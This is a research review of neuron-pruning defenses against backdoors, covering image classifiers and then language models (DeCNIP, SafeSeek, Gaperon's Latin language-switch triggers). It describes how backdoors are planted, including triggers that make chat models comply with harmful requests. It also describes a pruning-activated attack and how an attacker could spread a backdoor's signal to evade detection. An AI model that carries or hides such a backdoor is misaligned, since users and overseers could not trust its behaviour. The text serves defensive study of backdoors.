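Here L is the error on clean images, the maximum is over all perturbations up to a set size, and α balances the two terms. The first term protects accuracy and the second penalizes keeping fragile neurons. ANP deletes every neuron whose multiplier ends up below 0.2.

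Wu and Wang tested ANP on ResNet-18, a standard image network with 4,810 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With 500 clean images, ANP reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. Fine-pruning with the same images left a 65% success rate for an attack whose trigger blends a pattern into the whole picture. ANP involves no retraining, so these results are cleaner evidence for pruning than the 2018 results.

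Against the blended trigger, ANP deleted 233 neurons, about 5% of the network, and reduced the attack success rate to 0.5%. When Wu and Wang made the search for perturbations more thorough, ANP deleted 296 neurons, but the attack still succeeded 31% of the time. So many neurons then looked fragile that ANP could no longer pick out the right ones to delete. The number of neurons a defense deletes is therefore a poor measure of how well it worked.

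How well pruning works also depends on the layer. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, deleting two neurons in the second layer cut the attack success rate to 0.4% and left clean accuracy at 99%. Deleting 150 neurons from the fully connected layer left the attack success rate at 4.4% and clean accuracy at 92.5%. Apparently, a few neurons can carry a backdoor in one layer while the same backdoor is much harder to separate in another. This helps the defender, because if every signal has to pass through each layer in turn, it is enough to remove the backdoor in the layer where the fewest neurons carry it.

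#### Two-peaked neurons

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) examined the values that neurons compute before the activation function. For most neurons, the values from clean and triggered images together formed roughly one bell curve, but for backdoor neurons they formed two separate curves.

A defender with only clean images can't see the second curve directly, but many networks keep an indirect record of it. Their batch normalization layers store the mean and variance of each neuron's values from training, when some of the images were poisoned. Zheng and colleagues compared these with the mean and variance on clean images, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

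D = ln(σ′/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ′)²)/(2σ′²) − ½

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on clean images, and μ′ and σ′ are the stored values. They deleted neurons whose D was far above the average for their layer.

This method needs a concentrated backdoor, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 10% of the training images contain the trigger, and a neuron's values on clean images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the trigger raises one neuron's value by 5, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 3.25, so D is about 0.28. If the same signal is spread evenly over 25 neurons, it raises each by 1. Each stored mean is then 0.1 and each variance is 1.09, so D is about 0.006, or 44 times smaller. Random variation between clean samples could easily hide a difference that small. If backdoors were usually spread evenly over whole layers, we would expect this method to mostly fail.

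ANP mostly worked. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the success rate of all seven attacks to 7% or less, and ten clean images were enough against three of them. In a harder test on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with an attack that slightly warps the picture, ANP left the attack success rate at 87% and lowered accuracy by more than six points. Zheng and colleagues' method brought the success rate to 0.01% with no loss of accuracy. The model therefore did have a set of neurons that the backdoor needed and that could be removed without hurting accuracy. ANP missed this set, and its result alone could have suggested that none existed.

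#### Heavy neurons and useful neurons

In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) first train the network to misclassify clean images, which damages its ordinary features and leaves the backdoor largely intact. They then try to restore clean accuracy by adjusting only one multiplier per neuron, and delete the neurons whose multipliers fall close to zero. In one case, deleting 41 neurons cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.2%.

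Weight size can also help identify backdoor neurons. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, so a neuron with large weights should be important for something. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, found that backdoor neurons tend to have larger weights than their contribution to clean accuracy would explain. Their method uses this mismatch to choose 30 neurons to delete from each model. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the mean attack success rate from about 99% to 4%. The paper reports an average clean-accuracy loss of 2.2 points, but its figures for the ten attacks imply only 0.7.

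Thirty neurons are about 0.6% of a ResNet-18. If the backdoor had been spread evenly over every layer, deleting them would have left almost all of its signal in place. But each neuron here is a whole convolutional channel, with an average of about 2,300 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. The claim that 30 neurons carry a backdoor is weaker than it sounds, because one channel can serve several functions.

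Li, Jiang and Yi found that some neurons contribute to both normal classification and the backdoor. They deleted neurons one at a time and measured the change in error on clean and on triggered images. Deleting some neurons, which they call hybrid, raised both errors. These neurons appeared in models with ordinary backdoors, which nobody had designed to share neurons with normal classification. But the overlap in these models was too small for pruning to greatly reduce accuracy on clean images.

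*Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) compares pruning methods on the last convolutional layer of one backdoored model. Fine-pruning, the original method, deleted 88 dormant neurons, but none of the likely backdoor neurons were among them. Reconstructive pruning and a method based on how strongly each neuron can react to its input deleted only 33 neurons each, including the likely backdoor neurons, so pruning could reach the backdoor in this model.

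*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for neurons to keep rather than neurons to remove. It traces each prediction on clean images backward through the network to estimate how much every neuron contributed. It keeps the most useful 60% and suppresses the rest while retraining, then trains two linked versions of the network to recover the lost accuracy. After this treatment, 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 had a mean success rate of 2.6%. Because it includes so much retraining, CL-Guard is weaker evidence about where backdoors are located than methods that only delete neurons.

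### Where pruning stands now

These papers often test one another's methods, and their results differ considerably. The table gives the mean attack success rate on CIFAR-10 after each defense was applied, so lower is better.

| Tested by | Attacks | Fine-pruning | ANP | Reconstructive | Magnitude-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 6 | 21.3% | 1.2% | – | – |
| *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* | 6 | 61.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | – |
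| Li, Jiang and Yi | 10 | 60.2% | 14.3% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 11 | 23.2% | 81.5% | – | – |
| Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* | 9 | 24.6% | – | 13.6% | 3.4% |

The overall attack success rate reported after ANP ranges from 1.2% to 81.5%. The sets of attacks differ, but that can't explain the whole range. Against the blended trigger alone, Wu and Wang report 0.5% and Xiao and colleagues report 96%, even though Xiao and colleagues gave the defense ten times as much clean data. Xiao and colleagues used the default settings of a shared test suite, whereas Li, Jiang and Yi adjusted each defense to perform its best. Settings are probably the main reason for the gap. This is a problem for pruning because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune the settings to lower the attack success rate. Wu and Wang suggest tuning against a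 known attack and hoping that the settings carry over.

Yang and colleagues presented the most recent comparison at a computer vision conference in 2026. Their own defense left a mean of 0.5%. It identifies the attacker's target class, retrains the network so that clean images from other classes score well below the threshold for that class, and then prunes and fine-tunes the final layer. The best method now therefore uses pruning as one of several steps, though magnitude-based pruning was not much worse.

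Averages also hide how much these defenses vary from attack to attack. Reconstructive pruning's 13.6% average comes mostly from one attack, DFST, which shapes the network's internal representations during training. The method left DFST at 99.9% and the other eight attacks at 2.8% on average. Magnitude-based pruning left DFST at 20%, and Yang and colleagues' method left it at 0.7%. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, found that most attacks leave identifiable backdoor neurons but that an attacker can avoid leaving them.

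Pruning can activate a backdoor. Yang and colleagues include an attack that stays inactive until someone prunes the model to make it smaller. Its success rate was 0.4% in the original model and 99.99% after ordinary pruning removed half the network. Fine-pruning the model beforehand reduced the later success rate only to 83%, although magnitude-based pruning reduced it to 5%.

The bigger limitation is that researchers have mostly tested defenses on networks trained on small datasets. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that over 73% used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about a fifth used ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and more than a million photographs. When they ran 16 defenses themselves, only one worked well on ImageNet-1K, and it acts before training, so it can't help someone who receives a finished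 model. The others left the backdoor active or ruined the model.

Those experiments didn't include fine-pruning, ANP, reconstructive pruning or magnitude-based pruning, so it is still unknown how well these methods work at that scale. Li, Jiang and Yi report a mean attack success rate of 4.1% on ImageNet photographs, but with only 12 classes. Yang and colleagues report 0.95% for the same method on a ResNet-34 whose clean accuracy was about 83% before the defense. That accuracy is well above what a ResNet-34 normally reaches on all thousand classes, so they probably used a subset as well.

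A network with 4,810 neurons and only ten classes to tell apart may have spare capacity, and in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, superposition had no benefit when a network had enough capacity. None of these pruning studies measured how many features their networks stored. They show that a few removable neurons often carry a backdoor in small image classifiers, but superposition may be least likely to interfere with pruning in these networks.

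## Pruning a small set of neurons in language models

At least one defense that alters a small set of neurons seems to work in language models. In July 2026, Li and colleagues reported that DeCNIP cut the mean attack success rate on five backdoored chat models from 65.2% to 2.9% by altering about 0.1% of the neurons, with little loss of general ability. Superposition should be more likely to defeat pruning in these models than in image classifiers, because a language model has far more to represent than ten classes of small photographs.

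### How DeCNIP chooses neurons

The backdoors in these tests make a chat model carry out harmful requests it would normally refuse. Li and colleagues planted them using four methods, some based on fine-tuning and others on editing weights, with triggers such as "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024".

Once its search has found a working trigger, DeCNIP computes two averages for each neuron: a, the mean activation without the trigger, and a′, the mean activation on harmful requests with the trigger. The mean without the trigger gives equal weight to harmful and harmless requests. DeCNIP selects a neuron if either of these holds:

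- its activation jumps: a and a′ are both positive, a′ − a > η and (a′ − a)/a > λ
- it changes sign: a and a′ have opposite signs and |a′ − a| > η

Depending on the model, η is between 1 and 1.5 and λ is 0.25 or 0.5.

These models have gated layers, and DeCNIP separately checks and damps the two numbers whose product is a neuron's activation. With a damping factor of 0.1, damping one of them leaves the neuron with at most 10% of its activation, and damping both leaves less than 1%. Across models and attacks, DeCNIP damps 0.04% to 0.13% of the outputs of three matrices, including the matrix V, whose outputs aren't true neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, these matrices have about a million outputs, so even 0.08% of them would be roughly 840.

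The rule can also select neurons that have nothing to do with the backdoor. For example, a neuron might have a mean activation of 4 on harmless requests, which the model answers, and 0 on harmful ones, which it refuses. With the trigger, the model answers the harmful requests too, and the neuron's mean is again 4. Without the trigger, the combined mean for both kinds of request is 2, so the activation appears to double and DeCNIP selects the neuron, even though 4 is its normal mean on harmless requests. Such neurons may be common, since Li and colleagues found that the trigger moved the middle-layer activations of harmful prompts toward those of harmless ones.

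### Results

The table gives averages over the five models and four attacks. The last column is the share of HumanEval programming problems that the model solves on its first try.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| Ordinary pruning | 29.9% | 26.8% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 22.6% | 31.8% |
| Attention-head pruning (PURE) | 31.8% | 10.8% |
| Attention-head pruning (gradient-based) | 31.1% | 15.6% |
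| DeCNIP | 2.9% | 50.8% |

The 2.9% may be slightly too low. The paper reports an attack success rate of 0.01% for Qwen3 8B in one table and 2.08% in another, and its attack-by-attack figures imply an overall mean of about 3.4%. These figures are for the triggers that DeCNIP found. With the attackers' original triggers, which the defense had no access to, the mean was 2.5%. On the much larger Llama-2-70B, DeCNIP reduced the attack success rate from 56.5% to 7.3%.

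Pruning reduced performance more in conversation than in programming. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversations out of ten, Qwen2.5's score fell from 8.2 to 7.4 and Llama 3.1's from 7.9 to 7.2.

An ablation in the paper separates the effect of damping true neurons from that of damping the outputs of V. For one of the four attacks, Li and colleagues left V alone and damped only the other two matrices. They report that the mean attack success rate fell from 69% to 4.9%, compared with 1.4% for the full method. Damping true neurons therefore accounts for most of the reduction, although 11% of attacks still succeeded on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.4% under the full method.

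The fine-tuning average combines very different results across models. Safety fine-tuning left the attack success rate above 50% on both Llama models but reduced it to between 1% and 3% on the other three. The defense was useless on Qwen2.5, because the share of programming problems solved fell from 75% to 0.4%. On Qwen3, that share fell only from 81% to 73%, and the attack success rate was 3.1%. So retraining that targets no particular neurons can also remove some of these backdoors, with a moderate loss of programming ability.

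The pruning baselines are weak. "Ordinary pruning" is a compression method that isn't designed to find backdoors, and the other two remove attention heads. Li and colleagues didn't adapt adversarial neuron pruning or any of its successors from image classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show whether DeCNIP's rule for choosing neurons is better than others.

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) introduced the gradient-based method for BERT, an older language model, trained here to label text as positive or negative. Following the reasoning behind fine-pruning, the method removes the attention heads whose weights matter least on clean data, then fine-tunes the rest of the model. Against a trigger based on sentence structure, fine-tuning alone left 41.7% of negative texts labeled positive, and the gradient-based method reduced this to 31.7%.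 Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate and no pruning reached 33.4%, so pruning added little here.

### What happens when the damping gets stronger

Li and colleagues varied the damping factor on three models with the "Discussing OpenAI" backdoor. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the share of programming problems solved.

| Damping factor | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
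| 0 (deleted) | 0.1% / 0.5% | 0.4% / 0.9% | 4.2% / 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% / 4.5% | 2.4% / 1.3% | 4.7% / 12.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% / 47.9% | 4.7% / 79.3% | 4.8% / 57.4% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% / 48.5% | 41.7% / 79.5% | 8.6% / 59.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% / 48.8% | 68.5% / 80.2% | 15.0% / 59.2% |
| 1 (no defense) | 86.5% / 48.9% | 78.5% / 81.0% | 26.5% / 60.4% |

The paper lists the default factor as 0.01 in its table of settings but as 0.1 in the text. The main results must come from 0.1, because they match the row for 0.1 exactly and a factor of 0.01 would have ruined the models.

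Pruning in the usual sense, with a factor of 0, therefore fails on all three models because it stops the backdoor but also destroys the model's ability to program. Li and colleagues conclude that such strong damping suppresses neurons the model needs for general reasoning, as one would expect if the selected neurons are also used for ordinary tasks.

At a factor of 0.1, the selected neurons have lost at least 90% of their activation, but performance has dropped by three points or less. Nearly all the damage comes from removing the rest. This is odd, because if the neurons contributed to ordinary performance in proportion to their activation, most of the damage should have appeared by a factor of 0.1.

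A few extremely important units could explain this. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 language models for the smallest set of units whose removal makes the model collapse (*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*). In Llama 3 8B, setting five units to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 11 to about 1.5 million. Removing three units was enough to make a 72-billion-parameter model collapse. The collapse is also sudden. One 70-billion-parameter model still gave "Paris" a 46% probability as the capital of France after losing two units, but only 0.0005% after losing a third.

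Qin and colleagues define neurons much more broadly than the strict definition does, and the critical ones tend to be at the matrix V, where DeCNIP also intervenes. DeCNIP's cutoff η is an absolute change in activation, so it tends to select units with large activations, which could easily include a few critical ones. Such a unit might still work at a tenth of its normal size but not at a hundredth. In that case the collapse would be weak evidence about whether the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary features, and excluding a handful of units might make it safe to delete the rest completely. Li and colleagues don't identify which of the damped units cause the collapse.

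### What a 0.1% intervention proves

DeCNIP's success is consistent with the backdoor being concentrated in the selected neurons. But weakening only the backdoor's strongest neurons could also stop it, by pushing its signal below the threshold for the planted behavior. In the damping table, a factor of 0.5 cut the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 from 87% to 15%, even though the selected neurons kept a good part of their activation. This suggests that the backdoor can fail while much of its signal remains, so neurons that DeCNIP missed could be carrying a large share. The same factor barely helped on Qwen3, which suggests that the backdoor's signal there is further above the threshold.

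Activation patching could help settle this by copying the selected neurons' activations from triggered prompts into harmful prompts without the trigger. If the model then complied, those neurons would be enough to produce the backdoor behavior on their own. Li and colleagues tested only whether damping the neurons stops the behavior.

They also report no control in which they damp an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Without one, it is hard to rule out that these backdoors are so fragile that many disturbances of this size would restore the refusals. A fair control would draw neurons from the same layers with similarly large activations, since damping nearly silent neurons would do almost nothing.

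The paper also doesn't test attackers who know about the defense. Suppose a backdoor raises five neurons by 4 each, and later layers add these changes into a signal of 20. An attacker could instead train the model to raise 25 neurons by 0.8 each. The total would be the same, but every change would be below η, so the jump rule would select none of these neurons. It is unclear whether an attacker could do this without weakening the backdoor, but attackers have already beaten neuron pruning in image classifiers by controlling which neurons the backdoor uses.

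DeCNIP provides good evidence that damping a small set of neurons can disable today's standard backdoors in language models, but much weaker evidence that those neurons contain the whole backdoor or serve no other function.

### How concentrated ordinary behavior is

A backdoor concentrated in a few neurons is more plausible if language models also use few neurons for their ordinary behavior. Until recently, many researchers considered neurons the wrong unit for studying how models produce behavior. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) described neurons as polysemantic and hard to interpret, and built circuits from more interpretable features instead. Other researchers have since disabled backdoors in some of the base models DeCNIP was tested on by clamping sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

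Arora and colleagues, who needed only about 200 neurons to account for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, used the benchmark that Marks and colleagues had built. Their result depended on how they scored the neurons. With an older method based on averaged gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The gap closed when they switched to a method called RelP, which gives each neuron the score

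(v − v′) · ∂m/∂v

Here v is the neuron's activation on an input such as "The parents", v′ is its activation on "The parent", and m is the model's preference for the right verb. The derivative comes from a simplified copy of the model that treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. Noise in the scoring method can therefore make a behavior look more spread out than it is.

DeCNIP uses only something like the first factor, the change in activation. It can therefore select a neuron that reacts strongly to the trigger but doesn't affect the answer, and miss one whose small change in activation has a large effect. A backdoor defense that also scored neurons by their effect on the answer might need to damp even fewer.

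Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the same model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They identified 257 neurons with high scores and sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. But one of the six groups had no such effect, and the researchers had excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand.

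Arithmetic looks even more concentrated. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) describe earlier work that traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. They studied transcoders, which are like SAEs but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. When they removed the contributions of the transcoder features that matched those neurons, addition accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

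They then compared the features of 13 transcoders with the neurons of the original models. In the later layers, features that closely copied a single neuron accounted for more than half of all feature activity, and for 83% in the largest Gemma model. Most of the features that reappeared when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start were also of this kind. If language models stored everything in evenly spread directions, transcoder features, which can point in any direction, would be unlikely to keep matching individual neurons.

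Interpretability benchmarks also support this, but less convincingly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) found that neurons and SAE features score in a similar range on eight standard measures. One measure is how well a simple classifier can identify concepts from the activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, SAE features scored 0.879 and neurons 0.876, but a model with random weights scored 0.837, so this test hardly distinguishes a good set of features from a poor one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also casts doubt on how useful SAEs are for isolating variables that researchers already know a model uses.

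There are some good objections to this. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that looking for the smallest circuit that still performs a task can produce a misleading account of how the model does it. That argument concerns models trained to have few connections, and it is weaker against the verb-agreement result because Arora and colleagues also tested the model without their 200 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons are about as specific as transcoder features only when the neurons are highly active. At lower activations, the same neuron responds to several unrelated things, so deleting it would affect more than the examples that activate it most strongly suggest.

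Their most worrying result for pruning comes from a test of 1,500 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. For 76% of the phrases, the feature's strongest activation was on the phrase itself. For neurons the figure was close to zero, even though the chosen neurons' activations usually indicated whether the phrase was present. Many triggers are short phrases like these, including "Discussing OpenAI". Neurons that closely match transcoder features are also rare in early layers, where a model presumably begins to detect the words. A defender will therefore probably not find a neuron dedicated to the trigger phrase. The neurons that carry the trigger's effect in later layers may be a better target, but the model is also more likely to use them for other things.

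## Circuit evidence that triggers reuse the model's ordinary machinery

The main obstacle to pruning may be that the backdoor overlaps with the model's ordinary machinery, regardless of how many neurons carry it. The best evidence comes from Gaperon's Latin triggers, which switch English text to French or German.

These backdoors are very reliable even though the models saw each poisoned sample only once. *Gaperon* reports that the French trigger worked on 91.2% of test documents in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 99.3% in the 24-billion-parameter model. The German trigger did almost as well. Researchers know the triggers and can easily measure a change of language, so they can trace how the signal gets from the trigger to the output language.

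### Attention heads that serve both triggers and ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues compared the attention heads that matter for a trigger with those that matter for ordinary language choice in each model. They identified the trigger heads using their patching test with real and fake Latin phrases. To identify the language heads, they translated the openings of trigger-free English passages into French, German, Italian or Spanish, patched each head's average activation from the translated openings into the English ones, and measured how much more likely a continuation in that language became.

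They kept the top ten heads from each list and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = X / (20 − X)

where X is the number of shared heads. Across the three model sizes and two languages, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the trigger shared between three and six of its top ten heads with ordinary language. The middle-sized model has 1,024 heads, and two random lists of ten would share only about 0.1 heads on average, for a J below 0.01. Poisoning doesn't seem to have created the language heads, since Italian and Spanish have no triggers and yet depend on many of the same ones.

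A shared head could still do two unrelated jobs, for example if the model had packed two features into it. To check this, Lasnier and colleagues took the most important shared head in each model and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases and 0.13 in the sixth, French in the smallest model. The outputs for French and German were close to perpendicular to each other. Two unrelated features in superposition would probably give a cosine near zero, so the trigger seems to make this head do much the same job it does in ordinary French or German.

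Lasnier and colleagues next removed the shared heads and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. For German, perplexity on the continuation rose by about 0.2 to 50, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. This is the trade-off the overlap argument predicts. For French, removing the heads made almost no difference in the two larger models, with or without the trigger. The researchers suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have several ways to produce it.

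A defender who pruned these heads from the two larger models would probably leave both the French backdoor and the models' ability to use French intact. Two behaviors can share components that neither strictly needs. The Jaccard index also ignores how much each head contributes, and the cutoff of ten heads is a judgment call.

### Following the French trigger through the model

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the French trigger's token vectors with random noise, which stops the 8-billion-parameter model from switching to French, and then restored one component's activation from an undisturbed run. They scored each component by

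recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupt) / (D_clean − D_corrupt) × 100%

where D is the model's average score for a set of French next tokens minus its average score for a set of English ones. A component with 0% recovery does nothing by itself to bring the French back, and one with 100% brings it back completely.

#### Gathering the trigger

The trigger is three words long, or nine tokens. Between layers 3 and 7 of the model's 32 (numbered from 0), attention heads move information from these tokens to the last position, where the model predicts what comes next. No single head recovers more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The layer range fits the finding by Lasnier and colleagues that the trigger's representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through all three models.

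The heads seem to assemble each word separately and then add up the results. Five of the six possible word orders switched the model to French at least 96% of the time, and the full reversal did so 70% of the time. When the nine tokens were shuffled across word boundaries, the model favored French on only 12% of prompts.

So the backdoor is spread out at this stage, consistent with the superposition argument, but across attention heads, which pruning MLP neurons wouldn't touch. If the heads' effects simply add up, pruning the ten heads with the largest effects would still leave at least three quarters of the signal. It is also unclear how much the model relies on these early heads for ordinary text, because the overlap that Lasnier and colleagues found is mostly in the upper layers, such as layers 27 and 30.

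#### Crossing the middle layers

From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at the last position. Linear probes miss it for much of this stretch, although they classify ordinary French correctly at every layer. Restoring the output of any single MLP layer between layers 5 and 30 gave no positive recovery. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the negative scores, between −5% and −20%, to a known artifact of putting one clean activation into an otherwise corrupted run.

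This may be the hardest result for neuron pruning to deal with. The residual stream carries earlier outputs forward by default, so a signal can pass through more than twenty layers without any MLP having to renew it. A defender could examine every neuron in those layers and find none that the backdoor depends on. Pruning only the layer where the fewest neurons carry the backdoor may therefore fail in a transformer, even though it can be enough in an image classifier.

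However, an artifact of up to 20 points could hide a small positive contribution. The attention heads in layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Nobody knows what these heads contribute, and switching off that layer's attention output did not reliably stop the trigger.

The claim that the signal is perpendicular to natural French also needs qualifying. Kulumba and colleagues estimated the direction for French from 30 pairs of translated sentences, and the pairs agreed well only up to layer 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is best hidden, there is no stable French direction to compare the signal with. The probes' failure is still informative, but the researchers trained the probes on just 30 sentence pairs too. A probe may also detect only one of several directions that separate the two languages.

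#### Turning the signal into French

The MLP in the last layer recovers about 62% of the effect, nearly three times as much as any other component. The probes also start to classify the text as French at this layer. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that this MLP handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, which would make it very hard to prune one without the other.

Work on ordinary multilingual models makes this plausible. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, scored neurons in models such as Llama 3 8B by how far each one moves the activations toward the region typical of a given language. They searched the last dozen layers for neurons that prepare output in that language, and most of the 1,000 highest-scoring ones were in the final layer. Their overlap figures for four language pairs imply that roughly 370 to 680 of each language's top 1,000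 neurons also served the other language. They didn't test French. Arora and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B has many language-specific neurons spread throughout the model, and that no single neuron controls the output language.

Kulumba and colleagues patched the MLP layer as a whole, so their results show that the trigger and ordinary French involve the same layer, but not that they use the same neurons. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and the trigger could in principle use different ones from ordinary French. A defender would want to know how much of the 62% comes from neurons that ordinary French hardly uses.

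Pruning the last MLP might not be enough. The median value of D was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with the noise, a gap of 6.4. If the MLP supplies 62% of that gap, removing its contribution would lower D by about 4, to 1.5, which still favors French. This estimate is rough because the experiment measured how much the MLP's contribution raises D when added to a run with the noise, and removing it from a run with the trigger could lower D by a different amount.

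The two studies also differ on the late attention heads. Lasnier and colleagues found some of the strongest shared heads in layers 27 and 30, while Kulumba and colleagues found no attention layer with a larger effect than layer 17. They used different baselines and different measures of French, which may explain the difference. If the late heads contribute little to the French trigger, that would explain why removing them had so little effect.

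#### The last position as a bottleneck

Kulumba and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, corrupting the last position of a working trigger at a single layer. This stopped the switch to French at every layer they tried. Corrupting the other eight trigger positions from layer 28 onward did almost nothing. The noise used for corruption had produced degenerate text in six of ten test cases, so they repeated the main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. Corrupting the last position this way still removed about 95% of the effect.

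Corrupting that position can also turn the model's output into nonsense. The last position holds everything the model is about to use to predict the next token, so corrupting it would do damage even if the trigger had its own separate set of neurons. The damage therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor is inseparable from the model's normal abilities. Kulumba and colleagues didn't measure the damage systematically, and they leave open whether the trigger's direction can be separated from that of natural French. Antoun and colleagues later trained sparse autoencoders on the same models to look for smaller targets within that position.

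The full three-stage account rests on one trigger in one model. Kulumba and colleagues dropped the German trigger because its results were too noisy to interpret, probably because German made up less than 1% of the training data. Another model family, Apertus, has a planted trigger for German, but Antoun and colleagues could not get it to work reliably. That trigger had only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice.

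A language switch may also be an unusually favorable case for the overlap argument, because any backdoor that makes a model write French has to use the model's existing ability to write French. A backdoor that outputs one fixed sentence might rely much less on the model's existing abilities.

### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Gaperon learned its triggers during pretraining, along with its other abilities. Many attackers would instead fine-tune a pretrained model, and the evidence on backdoors added that way is more favorable to pruning.

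In an early study of this kind, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) so that a three-word phrase made it produce toxic text. They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its average. The MLPs in the first few layers mattered most, and replacing anything after the eighth of the 24 layers had little effect, whereas Gaperon's French trigger depends mainly on the last MLP.

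Replacing the MLP in the second, third or fourth layer cut the attack success rate from 29% to between 13% and 19%, and replacing the second and third together lowered it only to 12%. Replacing the first layer's MLP eliminated the backdoor, but the model could no longer write coherently. So here too, removing a single MLP layer could not stop the backdoor without ruining the model. But this was a weak backdoor in a small model, and removing a whole layer is far cruder than pruning selected neurons.

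Individual attention heads can also matter far more than they do in Gaperon. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disrupting a single head in a critical layer lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. The models in that experiment had several backdoors that had clustered, so the result may not be typical of a model with only one.

The strongest evidence against the overlap view comes from *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned three backdoors into Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The first made the model refuse any request that began with three Latin-sounding words, much like Gaperon's triggers. The second made it comply with harmful requests containing the letters "cf", and the third made it misclassify news stories rewritten as poetry.

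To find the neurons to remove, they gave each neuron an on-off switch and trained the switches by gradient descent. The training rewarded normal answers both with and without the trigger, and penalized switching off too many neurons. The table shows the attack success rate before and after removal, first on the kind of data used to plant the backdoor and then on a different dataset.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | Same kind of data | Different dataset |
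|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| Llama, harmful requests | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| Llama, poetry | 0.14% | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| Qwen, harmful requests | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
| Qwen, poetry | 0.08% | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

Scores on three general benchmarks fell by at most 3.3 points. The models still work after this method switches neurons off entirely, whereas DeCNIP ruined models when it deleted its chosen neurons completely. At least for these backdoors, then, removing a small set of neurons stops most attacks with little loss of general performance. The poetry trigger, which remained the most effective on Llama after pruning, has no fixed words, so a model presumably has to detect it with features it already uses for ordinary text.

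The method needs examples with the trigger, which a real defender usually won't have. It also defines neurons broadly, counting the outputs of attention matrices. And because the switches are trained, it may find neurons whose removal happens to block the backdoor rather than the ones that normally carry it.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor occupies specialized neurons, separate from those behind ordinary abilities, but some of their figures suggest otherwise. They trained a second set of switches to find a group of neurons that could produce the backdoor with all the others turned off. In Llama, this group made up about 1.7% of the neurons, and they report that its overlap with the cleaned model is also 1.7% of all neurons. That would mean nearly the whole group is still there after the backdoor has stopped working. The Qwen figures show the same pattern, at about 6.8%. If these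 numbers are right, removing a few neurons can disable a backdoor while leaving in place most of the neurons that could produce it.

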